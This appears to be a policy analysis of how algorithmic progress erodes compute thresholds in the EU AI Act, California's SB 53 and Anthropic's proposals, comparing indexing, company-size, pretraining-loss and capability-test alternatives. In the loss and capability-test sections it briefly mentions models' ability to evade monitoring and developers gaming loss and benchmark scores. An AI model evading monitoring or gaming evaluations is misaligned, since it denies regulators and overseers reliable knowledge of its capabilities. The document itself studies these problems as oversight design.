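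According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a page of short posts on LessWrong, McCandlish also clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning. Without that detail, the company's figure could have covered only pretraining, and the model could have been legally over California's threshold.

Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, so the size of one training run no longer tracks what a model can do. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his post, reports his view that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research. Compute would still matter a great deal, but companies would use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

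Most of the year's Claude releases would not trigger the duty in California's law to publish facts about each new frontier model. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 on its own can miss capable models, and that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, outside the rules. The EU's threshold still catches many of the same models. McCandlish expects that lowering the American threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic has proposed since June, would bring more Claude models under regulation, which implies that several of them fall between 10^25 and 10^26.

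Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it is campaigning for a lower threshold. But McCandlish thinks a lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes its training is more efficient. He also conceded that publishing the information puts the company at some competitive disadvantage. Neither he nor Kaplan gave a figure for any single model, so the disclosure confirms that the 10^26 threshold has fallen behind the frontier but can't show whether g is nearer 3 or 6.

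### Why outsiders guessed too high

Most people outside the company believed otherwise. On 30 November, four days before the disclosure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP as a burden on small developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold.

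The long-run trend would lead one to expect a figure of 10^27. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 in its data, and assumes that the largest runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year. Starting from just over 10^26, that growth gives about 1.6 x 10^27 by December 2026. Some developer may well have trained a model of that size. But Anthropic was at or near the frontier with many models under 10^26, which is less than ten times the line that Sacks criticised. The "less capable" systems he wanted to protect are much closer to that line than he suggested.

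More careful estimates were also wrong. In a reply on backslashN's page, Vladimir Nesov explains that he had guessed Anthropic used about 3 x 10^26 FLOP for Opus 4, a line of Claude models. He had worked backwards from prices and profit margins and assumed the company trained with 8-bit arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations in the same time. After the disclosure, he halved his hardware estimate and assumed 16-bit arithmetic instead. Together these changes imply about a quarter of the FLOP, or 7.5 x 10^25.

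Nesov still thinks that Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, probably took more than 10^26 operations to train, which is consistent with "most". He guesses 3 x 10^26 for the first Fable 5. He believes methods that became available later in 2026 make training about three times as efficient, so training the same model again would now take about 10^26. He expects the next, larger model, which Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, to take about 1.5 x 10^27, down from his earlier forecast of 6 x 10^27. If he is right, the largest Claude models will keep crossing California's threshold for some time, while cheaper models that are nearly as capable stay below it.

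Overestimates of this kind distort measurements of erosion, because Ho and colleagues credit methods with whatever capability a model's compute does not explain. If an analyst believes a model took four times as much compute as it did, the estimate of b, the quality of its methods, is too low by 0.168 x ln 4, or 0.23, which is more than nine months of progress at the rate they estimate. An error of the same size every year would not affect the trend. But if outsiders have only recently begun to overestimate compute, because companies stopped scaling up as fast as expected, then methods have improved faster than the published estimates show.

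### How many models cross each threshold

Counts of models above a threshold are subject to the same uncertainty. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. It combined forecasts of spending on the largest training run, chip prices and run length with the historical spread of compute among models. The 2027 estimate ranged from about 10, if investment stalled and only one or two developers kept up, to about 80, if AI proved very lucrative and many companies competed.

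Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi's report that tens of models would probably pass it during 2026 is consistent with that forecast.

No regulator or research group has published a count for late 2026 to show which of Epoch AI's scenarios came true, but the Claude disclosure suggests a number closer to the low scenario. Anthropic's and OpenAI's bills show that investment didn't stall, but at least one leading company spent most of the money on something other than larger final runs. Epoch AI found that final runs use only a small part of research compute, so a developer can multiply its budget without training many more models above 10^26. A count based on spending trends would then be too high even if the spending forecast was right.

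The counting method also misses many of the models that matter for erosion. Epoch AI tracks "notable" models, meaning those that are state of the art, highly cited, expensive, widely used or historically important. When it made the projection, at least 324 models probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. It therefore warns that the projections cover only a fraction of the models far below the frontier. At g = 6, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2023 now needs about 4 x 10^23, which is in the range that outsiders track poorly. A regulator could see the number of models above its threshold rise every year and learn nothing about the models below it that had reached the same capability.

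### Who gets an old capability, and who gets a new one

Pilz and colleagues name two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance because it costs less. The performance effect lets a given budget buy a better model. Both happen at once, and the performance effect usually keeps the big spenders ahead.

They illustrate this with three kinds of developer, each with a constant budget. A large investor spends heavily to advance the frontier, a smaller company can afford significant training runs but doesn't try to lead, and a research group or individual has very little compute. Suppose capability X appears once a model is good enough. The large investor gets it first. An efficiency gain later brings it within reach of the smaller company, and another brings it to the individual, but by then the large investor has a better model and perhaps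 a new capability, Y.

This gives compute thresholds a reason to work that doesn't depend on erosion. If the largest spenders always encounter dangerous capabilities first, and always above the threshold, a regulator learns about each one from their reports before anyone else can build it, and has some time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues therefore want large developers to evaluate their models and share the results. They want governments to use the delay to build defences or, for a few especially dangerous capabilities, to limit their spread.

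The Claude disclosure weakens that reasoning. If a company with a very large research budget can reach new capabilities in runs below 10^26 FLOP, the first model with capability X may also fall under the threshold, and early warning then depends on whether the company volunteers it. The leaders' advantage in Pilz and colleagues' model comes from money, but the legal threshold applies to FLOP in a single run, and the two are much less closely linked than they used to be.

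How long the leaders stay ahead also varies by task. Where extra performance stops being useful, as with software that has to recognise a fixed set of spoken commands, smaller developers catch up and the lead disappears. Where people compete directly, as in high-speed trading or a lawsuit, a small lead can be worth a lot. The leaders' better models might help defend against dangerous capabilities, for example by detecting attacks made with weaker models. But Pilz and colleagues caution that some technologies favour the attacker. Even a very good protein predictor may not make it easy to find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one.

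Their account holds budgets fixed, but large investors have kept raising theirs, which strengthens the leaders' advantage and moves the frontier faster than the formula alone would suggest. It also assumes that everyone can use new methods at once, but companies keep many of them secret, which slows the access effect. Some dangers never come near a threshold. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year.

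Cost decides who gets access, and it falls faster than the FLOP required because chips also improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to figures Pilz and colleagues collected. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which had been at least $4.6 million in cloud computing two years earlier.

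In 2024 the think tank CNAS forecast that the cost of training a model to any given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years if trends continued. That is fourfold a year, the same rate Amodei guessed a year later. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of FLOP per dollar every 2.1 years, so chips alone contribute about 1.4-fold a year. Adding a threefold yearly gain in methods (g = 3) gives 4.2-fold a year, or about 1,260-fold in five years. At g = 2.55 the five-year fall would be about 560-fold, and at g = 6 about 40,000-fold.

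Less than three of the five years have passed, so it is too early to settle the forecast, which implies a fall of about 45-fold by December 2026. The same combinations of chips and methods give about 33-fold at g = 2.55, 50-fold at g = 3 and 340-fold at g = 6. The forecast has therefore held up well if efficiency is growing about threefold a year, as the V3 comparison suggests, but was much too cautious if the V4 comparison is more accurate. Chip shortages may have kept actual prices from falling as fast as the hardware improved, which would lower all of these figures by the same proportion.

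At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, reaching a capability that needed a run of that size in October 2023 would cost about $2.3 million in compute by December 2026 at g = 3, and under $300,000 at g = 6. A newcomer would also have to pay engineers and work out methods that the leading companies don't publish.

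## Proposals for adjusting or replacing fixed thresholds

Europe and the United States face pressure to move their compute thresholds in opposite directions. The most detailed advice to the European Commission is to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, while Anthropic wants Congress to adopt 10^25, lower than the 10^26 that California already uses.

### Which way to move the line

Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) examined compute thresholds for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*. They accept that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold over time, but weigh this against society's growing ability to defend itself and the limited number of models that a regulator can assess. They think the EU's threshold already catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no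 systemic risk, and they would use compute only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced.

Anthropic bases its case for a 10^25 threshold on how much training it thinks a potentially dangerous model needs.

Whether limited staff justifies a high threshold depends on what the regulator does with each model. If it must test every model itself, a low threshold would overwhelm it, since Kumar and Manning expect more than a hundred models above 10^25 FLOP within about two years. But the EU Act puts most of the testing on developers, and reading a notification takes far less work than running an evaluation. A regulator could set a low threshold for notification and a high one for its own testing.

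The case for a 10^26 threshold has also weakened. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI companies tended to put efficiency gains into larger models, so the best models would stay the largest. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, however, stayed below 10^26. If the Commission had adopted that threshold, its presumption of systemic risk would not have covered them. Erben and colleagues had warned that the field was moving quickly and that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

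A model trained with 3 x 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 would cost about $21 million at Heim and Koessler's price. Even at the slowest measured rate of progress, 2.1-fold a year, matching it with the methods of October 2023 would have taken 3 x 10^26 FLOP. So if 10^26 FLOP was the right threshold in 2023, a rule meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger should cover this one. The EU's current threshold does, but California's doesn't.

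### Amendment by officials

The simplest way to keep a threshold current is to let officials change the number. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that it writes after consulting national experts. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. The Commission can also revise the other criteria, such as the number of users, that it weighs when it designates a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

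This procedure is fast by legislative standards. A six-month delay is tolerable, since the compute needed for a given capability falls 1.7-fold in that time if efficiency triples every year. The larger delay comes before the procedure starts, because the Commission decides when an amendment is necessary. Experts and EU governments had urged an update by April 2026, as Bertuzzi reported, but at the end of July the Act still had the figure that negotiators agreed on in December 2023.

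SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. An ordinary bill passed during 2027 would take effect in January 2028. By then the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen another threefold at the middle rate of progress, or sixfold at the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated from test scores.

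Under the law, the department should also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know early whether the law applies to them. It should align its definition with any federal one that serves the same purpose. None of these factors is a reason to lower the threshold as methods improve, although the department must also consider technological developments in general.

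The United States briefly had the most flexible arrangement. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to define which models companies had to report and to update that definition regularly. A default threshold of 10^26 operations applied until the department issued its own definition. The order was revoked in 2025.

Companies worry that officials with discretion to change a threshold could change it for bad reasons. Anthropic proposes a review at least once a year, with procedural and judicial safeguards against overbroad use of the power. Erben and colleagues propose reviews twice a year that consider the number of models covered, recent gains in capability and evidence on algorithmic efficiency. A published review schedule would address the main failure of the old export limit on computers, which officials tended to revisit only after industry complained.

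But a review schedule doesn't determine whether the threshold goes up or down. Erben and colleagues' first two kinds of evidence could easily outweigh the last, because a regulator can count models much more reliably than it can measure efficiency. Under this design, the 3 x 10^25 model stays covered if the Commission keeps its current threshold, but not if it adopts its advisers' recommendation.

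### Indexing to effective compute

A legislature that wanted to keep a fixed capability covered could write the adjustment into the law, much as some laws tie pensions to consumer prices. The rule would hold effective compute constant:

new limit = original limit / growth in algorithmic efficiency since the original date

The table shows the limit at different rates of progress, assuming it starts at 10^26 FLOP and the regulator recalculates it every six months.

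| Time since the start | Efficiency grows 2.1-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 x 10^26 | 1.0 x 10^26 | 1.0 x 10^26 |
| 6 months | 6.9 x 10^25 | 5.8 x 10^25 | 4.1 x 10^25 |
| 12 months | 4.8 x 10^25 | 3.3 x 10^25 | 1.7 x 10^25 |
| 18 months | 3.3 x 10^25 | 1.9 x 10^25 | 6.8 x 10^24 |
| 24 months | 2.3 x 10^25 | 1.1 x 10^25 | 2.8 x 10^24 |

An indexed limit still lags behind efficiency gains. If the efficiency data are six months old when the regulator publishes a limit, and the limit stands for another six months, the data are a year old by the end. The limit is then three times too high if efficiency triples every year, and six times too high at the sixfold rate. With yearly reviews and data that are already a year old at publication, it ends up 9 or 36 times too high. The regulator could reduce these errors by projecting the recent trend forward,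 but might then set the limit too low if progress slows.

The starting date matters as much as the formula. An index that began at 10^26 in October 2023 would have fallen to 10^25 or lower by December 2026 at every rate in the table, so it would cover the 3 x 10^25 model. If the index began when California adopted the same number in September 2025, the threshold in December 2026 would be about 4 x 10^25 at the slowest rate, 2.7 x 10^25 at the middle rate and 1.2 x 10^25 at the fastest. The rule would then cover the model only if efficiency had grown more than about 2.7-fold a year, a rate within the range researchers dispute.

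The main obstacle to adjusting thresholds for efficiency is measuring the gains. Ho and colleagues estimated that required compute falls sixfold a year, but their range ran from no fall to 50-fold. Applied to a limit of 10^26 operations set in October 2023, that range would put the current limit anywhere from 10^26 down to about 5 x 10^20, which is less compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A court would be unlikely to accept a legal duty based on such an uncertain figure. Erben and colleagues want evidence about efficiency to inform reviews but, like Heim and Koessler, do not propose a formula.

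A government laboratory could measure efficiency gains by training models with old and new methods and comparing the compute they need. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators could fund such experiments, which they call prohibitively expensive for researchers. At Heim and Koessler's price, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000, but a run of 10^25 costs $7 million, and a proper comparison takes several runs. Small runs would miss some of the gains that appear only at scale. If these runs captured only the square root of a threefold yearly gain, an indexed threshold that began in September 2025 would now stand at about 5 x 10^25 FLOP, and the 3 x 10^25 model would fall below it. The laboratory could also test only published methods.

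AI companies can measure their own efficiency gains, but they have an incentive to underreport them, because a smaller reported gain would keep the threshold higher for the whole industry. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, might get around this problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation requiring them and says Anthropic has begun working with some. A statistics agency could use such evaluators to collect confidential figures from several companies and publish only the average, as it does for prices. The data would need legal protection, since Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative about the company's progress.

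An index would weaken the incentives that Ball criticised but not remove them. Developers can more easily stay below a fixed threshold as their training becomes more efficient. An indexed threshold falls as the industry improves, so a developer that improves at the average rate gains no exemption. A developer that improves faster than the others, or hides a method from the measurers, still gains an exemption.

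An indexed limit also has to stop falling at some point. If efficiency tripled every year, a limit indexed from October 2023 would now be 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP and would fall to about 3.7 x 10^23 in two years. A training run of that size would cost about $260,000 at Heim and Koessler's price, which many universities could afford. The regulator would have to set a floor or exempt small organisations, and the rule would then no longer cover models of the original capability built by the developers who are hardest to monitor.

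### Lines that follow the largest models

Erben and colleagues suggest two ways to make a threshold track the frontier automatically. The regulator could set it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, or tie it to the general growth in frontier training compute, which would make it less sensitive to any one company's decision. Either version would keep the number of covered models manageable without regular amendments, which suits their aim of monitoring the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

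The rule would cover the 3 x 10^25 model only if the largest known run were below 3 x 10^26. Sacks put the leading models at about 10^27, which would set the threshold at 10^26 and exempt the model. Nesov's guess of 3 x 10^26 for the first Fable 5 would set the threshold at the model's compute. If the long-run trend holds, the largest run will be about 1.6 x 10^27 by December 2026, and the threshold will be 1.6 x 10^26, about five times the model's compute.

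If a rule covered a fixed number of models, such as the top 20 by compute, it would be equally uncertain whether the 3 x 10^25 model was included. Under Epoch AI's central projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26, the model would be left out. Under its low projection of about 10, the twentieth model would be somewhere below 10^26, but no published counts show where. A ranking by test scores could include the 3 x 10^25 model, because Anthropic's figures suggest that a model of about this size can be among the best in the world.

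Developers would find the factor-of-ten rule hard to plan around. A company could start a training run expecting its model to be covered, then find it exempt because a rival had trained a larger one in the meantime. A company's own run could also exempt its other models. Nesov expects Anthropic's next large model to take about 1.5 x 10^27 FLOP. That run would raise the threshold to 1.5 x 10^26 and exempt most of the 2026 Claude models, whether or not anyone intended it. Because the threshold would always be a tenth of the largest run, publishing it would also reveal the size of that run, which companies treat as a secret.

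The deeper objection to a threshold that rises with the largest training run is that, by design, it stops covering older capabilities. If the largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year and efficiency triples, effective compute at the threshold grows about 14-fold a year. With a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run, developers could build a model as good as that run's without triggering the rule after about eleven months, even if nobody had found a defence against what it could do.

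Supporters can answer that the regulator would have learned of each capability from the first models to show it, as Pilz and colleagues hoped, and could use the interval to prepare. This trade-off is reasonable if the regulator does prepare and the interval is long enough, but backslashN worries that it is too short. Some plans for international agreements assume that governments can safely let better algorithms spread because they will monitor every cluster of chips large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, some unmonitored clusters may already be large enough, or may soon be.

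### A lower line with a test of company size

Anthropic (2026) proposes a lower compute threshold combined with a company-size test that exempts small developers. Its June 2026 framework would regulate a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue figure would rise with inflation. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that the tests would cover only a small number of companies.

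The 3 x 10^25 model is therefore covered if a large company trained it and exempt if a start-up did. The compute line has limited effect on a large company because, once the company qualifies, its twice-yearly risk reports must cover every model it offers to the public. Reducing one model's training compute to below 10^25 FLOP would not remove it from those reports. Only the separate documentation for each new release depends on that model's own FLOP.

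Sacks, a venture capitalist and former official, criticized the idea when a draft bill based on it circulated in Congress. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote in October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In November he added that established companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals, as EconoTimes reported.

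The size test meets most of this objection for now, since a start-up with little revenue and a modest research budget has no duties, whatever it trains. Sacks's word "eventually" is harder to dismiss. A company that earns $20 million a year from AI and triples its revenue every year passes $500 million in just under three years. Over the same period, cheaper chips will bring a 10^25 FLOP run within the budget of many more firms. The compute test would then exclude few of them, and revenue would almost alone determine which firms have duties. Whether that is a fault depends on one's view of the duties, though a company with $500 million in revenue can afford to test its models.

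A more practical worry is that a careless definition could make a company that fine-tunes someone else's model responsible for all of the compute used to train it. Fine-tuning an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's V4 adds a small amount of compute to a total near 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. An American law would need a similar rule.

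Lowering the threshold also helps only for a limited time. Cutting it from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets about two years of progress if efficiency triples every year, and 1.3 years if it increases sixfold. Anthropic acknowledges that the FLOP needed for dangerous models may fall and that a test based on capabilities may make sense later. The size test also exempts developers that the lower threshold was meant to cover, because a small company, a criminal group or a university that cheaply reaches an old and dangerous capability will never meet it.

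The table applies the designs so far to the model trained with 3 x 10^25 FLOP in December 2026.

| Rule | Line in December 2026 | Does it catch the model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold, unchanged | 10^25 | Yes |
| California threshold, unchanged | 10^26 | No |
| EU threshold, amended as Erben and colleagues advise | 10^26 | No |
| Index from 10^26 in October 2023 | 3.9 x 10^23 to 1.0 x 10^25 | Yes, at all the rates above |
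| Index from 10^26 in September 2025 | 1.2 x 10^25 to 4 x 10^25 | Only if efficiency grows faster than 2.7-fold a year |
| A tenth of the largest known run | Probably 3 x 10^25 to 1.6 x 10^26 | Probably not |
| Top 20 models by compute | Unknown; above 10^26 in Epoch AI's central case | Probably not |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 plus a size test | Only if a large company trained it |

### Regulating the company instead of the model

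If company size mostly determines which developers a law covers, the law could drop the compute threshold altogether. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* describes an earlier Anthropic plan that came close to this. It applied to companies with annual revenue of around $100 million, or with around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Dean Ball, the critic who expected compute thresholds to backfire, made a fuller case with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They propose that the law cover companies based on criteria such as total spending on AI research, and regulate each company's behavior as a whole.

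Kaplan's disclosure strengthens the case for a threshold based on a company's total research spending. If companies now put most of their compute into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, the size of one final run is a poor measure of what they can build. Total research spending includes all of this work, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting a run in two or by training a model on the outputs of a larger one. Risks such as theft of a model's weights, or misuse of a model that the company has not released, also depend more on the company's practices than on the FLOP used to train any one product.

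Tests based on company accounts look backward. A test based on the previous year's revenue, like SB 53's, would exempt a company throughout 2027 if it earned $400 million in 2026, even if it was on course for $1.2 billion. Companies also have latitude in what they count as AI revenue or research spending, and can spread both across subsidiaries, though SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliated companies. A law with no compute test would need another way to exclude a large bank that spends heavily on AI but trains no general-purpose models.

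Spending thresholds also erode, because the cost of a given capability falls faster than the FLOP it takes. If cost falls 4.2-fold a year, the spending needed to reach a fixed capability drops tenfold in 1.6 years, while the FLOP needed takes 2.1 years to drop that much if efficiency triples annually. A test based on company spending therefore makes sense for tracking the leading developers, whose budgets keep growing, but it does little about the spread of old capabilities to everyone else. Whether such a test would have covered DeepSeek when it trained V3 depends on how much of its earlier research and how many of its chips the law counted.

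### Limits on pretraining loss

Researchers at leading companies have recently proposed measuring the model directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that companies should compare their models by pretraining loss, which he believes tracks the main source of new and surprising abilities. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for instance by finding a successor to the tools that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble (central passage quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

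This would be a voluntary ceiling on development, whereas the legal thresholds only trigger duties. But a law could use the same measure as a trigger. Its advantage over FLOP is that two models with the same loss would count the same even if one took a tenth of the compute to train, so better pretraining methods would not weaken the threshold. Tenobrus, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, prefers loss to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

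Companies do not yet measure loss in comparable ways. OpenAI reports it per token, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. One divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.70 per token, while the other divides it into 1,250 and has a loss of 0.56. The gap of 0.14 equals almost eleven months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace, though neither model is better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test text for all the companies.

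Gaming is harder to fix. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, so it would pass any ceiling, yet it could be extremely capable. An inspector would spot that trick at once, but subtler ones exist, such as training for a slightly different objective or on data that spoils the score. Kaplan raised the same problem in his reply to Pachocki. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that he thinks a company could, at almost no cost, change its training to worsen its loss figure while leaving the model just as strong.

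Kaplan also objects that the measure ranks models incorrectly because it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model.

His remaining objection is that a ceiling would push companies into more reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier part of training. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The theory of directed technical change predicts this shift, since a rule that makes one route to capability harder raises the return on the others. Lorica also reports from the same reply that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

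Larsen and colleagues worry most about those unused improvements. Researchers would keep finding better methods while the ceiling stopped their company from using them. If somebody leaked or stole the methods, developers outside the agreement could use them at once, and if the ceiling rose, capabilities would jump. For compute thresholds, this would mean that small developers suddenly needed fewer FLOP to reach an old capability. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well, but they support the ceiling without that restriction because delay has value in itself and a weak standard can improve. They would want an outside body to judge compliance.

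Most of the objections are weaker if a model's loss triggers a duty to test and report instead of a halt to development. A developer has much less reason to cheat when it faces a few million dollars in paperwork than when it could lose its next product. Loss would still not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, though, and someone would still need to examine the unfinished model before later training changes it.

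### Capability tests

Kaplan wants companies to track loss, the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The EU Act already defines systemic risk by capability. A law could omit the Act's compute presumption and cover any model that scored above a set level on agreed tests. Coverage would then not depend on how efficient a model's algorithms were.

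Heim and Koessler's reasons for not starting with evaluations still apply to thorough tests for dangerous abilities, which are costly and inconclusive. They apply less to a screen with ordinary benchmarks, which developers run on their models anyway. But a developer that wants a low score can easily get one, for example by testing the model without tools or with limited reasoning. Scores are also available only after training, so the regulator would lose the early warning that a compute count provides. Erben and colleagues think developers know one to three weeks before pretraining starts that a model will cross a compute threshold.

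Anthropic's draft bill would filter by compute first and test capabilities afterward, as Heim and Koessler advise, so a model that the filter misses would never be tested. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine frontier companies and their models, and report within 72 hours if they found that a model could cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The department could then ask a federal judge to stop the release. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft translates the company's June framework but leaves out some of its newer ideas. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*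 (2026) rejects the draft even as a compromise.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators check for false reports by comparing each model's test scores with its reported compute and investigating models that score unusually well. This could help to close that gap, because the comparison would also flag honest developers with exceptionally efficient methods. Suppose that models trained with 3 x 10^25 FLOP typically score 2.6 on Ho and colleagues' scale. Using their average k of 0.168, a model trained with 5 x 10^24 FLOP should score about 2.3. If it scores 2.6 instead, it performs like a model trained with six times its compute, which gives the regulator a reason to examine it even though it is below every threshold in force. The Commission could then designate the model, while Californian officials would need a new power to act.

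### How the designs compare

Each design is slow, unpredictable, easy to game or short of data in some respect, as the table shows.

| Design | Lag behind better methods | Predictability for developers | Ease of gaming | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment by officials | Months for the procedure, often years before it starts | High between amendments | Moderate: smaller runs, work moved out of the count, lobbying | FLOP counts and evidence for each review |
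| Index to effective compute | About a year of progress with half-yearly updates | Moderate: the line almost always falls, but by an unknown amount | Moderate: companies can hide efficient methods | A trusted measure of efficiency, which does not yet exist |
| Line relative to the largest models | Permanent for old capabilities | Low: depends on rivals' runs | Moderate: one huge run frees many others | The size of every leading developer's largest run |
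| Lower line plus company size | Returns after about two years if efficiency triples yearly | High | Low for large companies, which must report on all public models | FLOP counts and company accounts |
| Company size alone | Little for the leaders, large for everyone else | High | Low if the law counts affiliates | Company accounts |
| Pretraining loss | None for pretraining, but misses reinforcement learning | Moderate: companies can forecast loss | High | A shared secret text and access to unfinished models |
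| Capability tests | None, but results come after training | Low before training ends | High unless outsiders run the tests | Test results for every plausible model |

The most predictable designs need only FLOP counts and financial accounts, but they all let old capabilities spread to small developers unnoticed. Indexing, loss and capability tests respond to better methods, but they depend on information that companies hold and have reasons to distort. California's review criteria favour the predictable designs because they call for early, simple and verifiable rules. A regulator that wants some protection against erosion could keep one of these designs as its main rule and add the comparison of scores with compute, which needs only figures that developers already produce.

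That comparison still requires reports from developers below the threshold. Anthropic's proposal and the American state laws impose no requirements on a small company with an efficient model. The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation that includes training compute, but exempts most open-source models. Anyone who releases a general model trained with more than perhaps 10^24 FLOP could be required to file a short report with the FLOP count and a few standard benchmark scores. The report would cost very little compared with a training bill of about $700,000.
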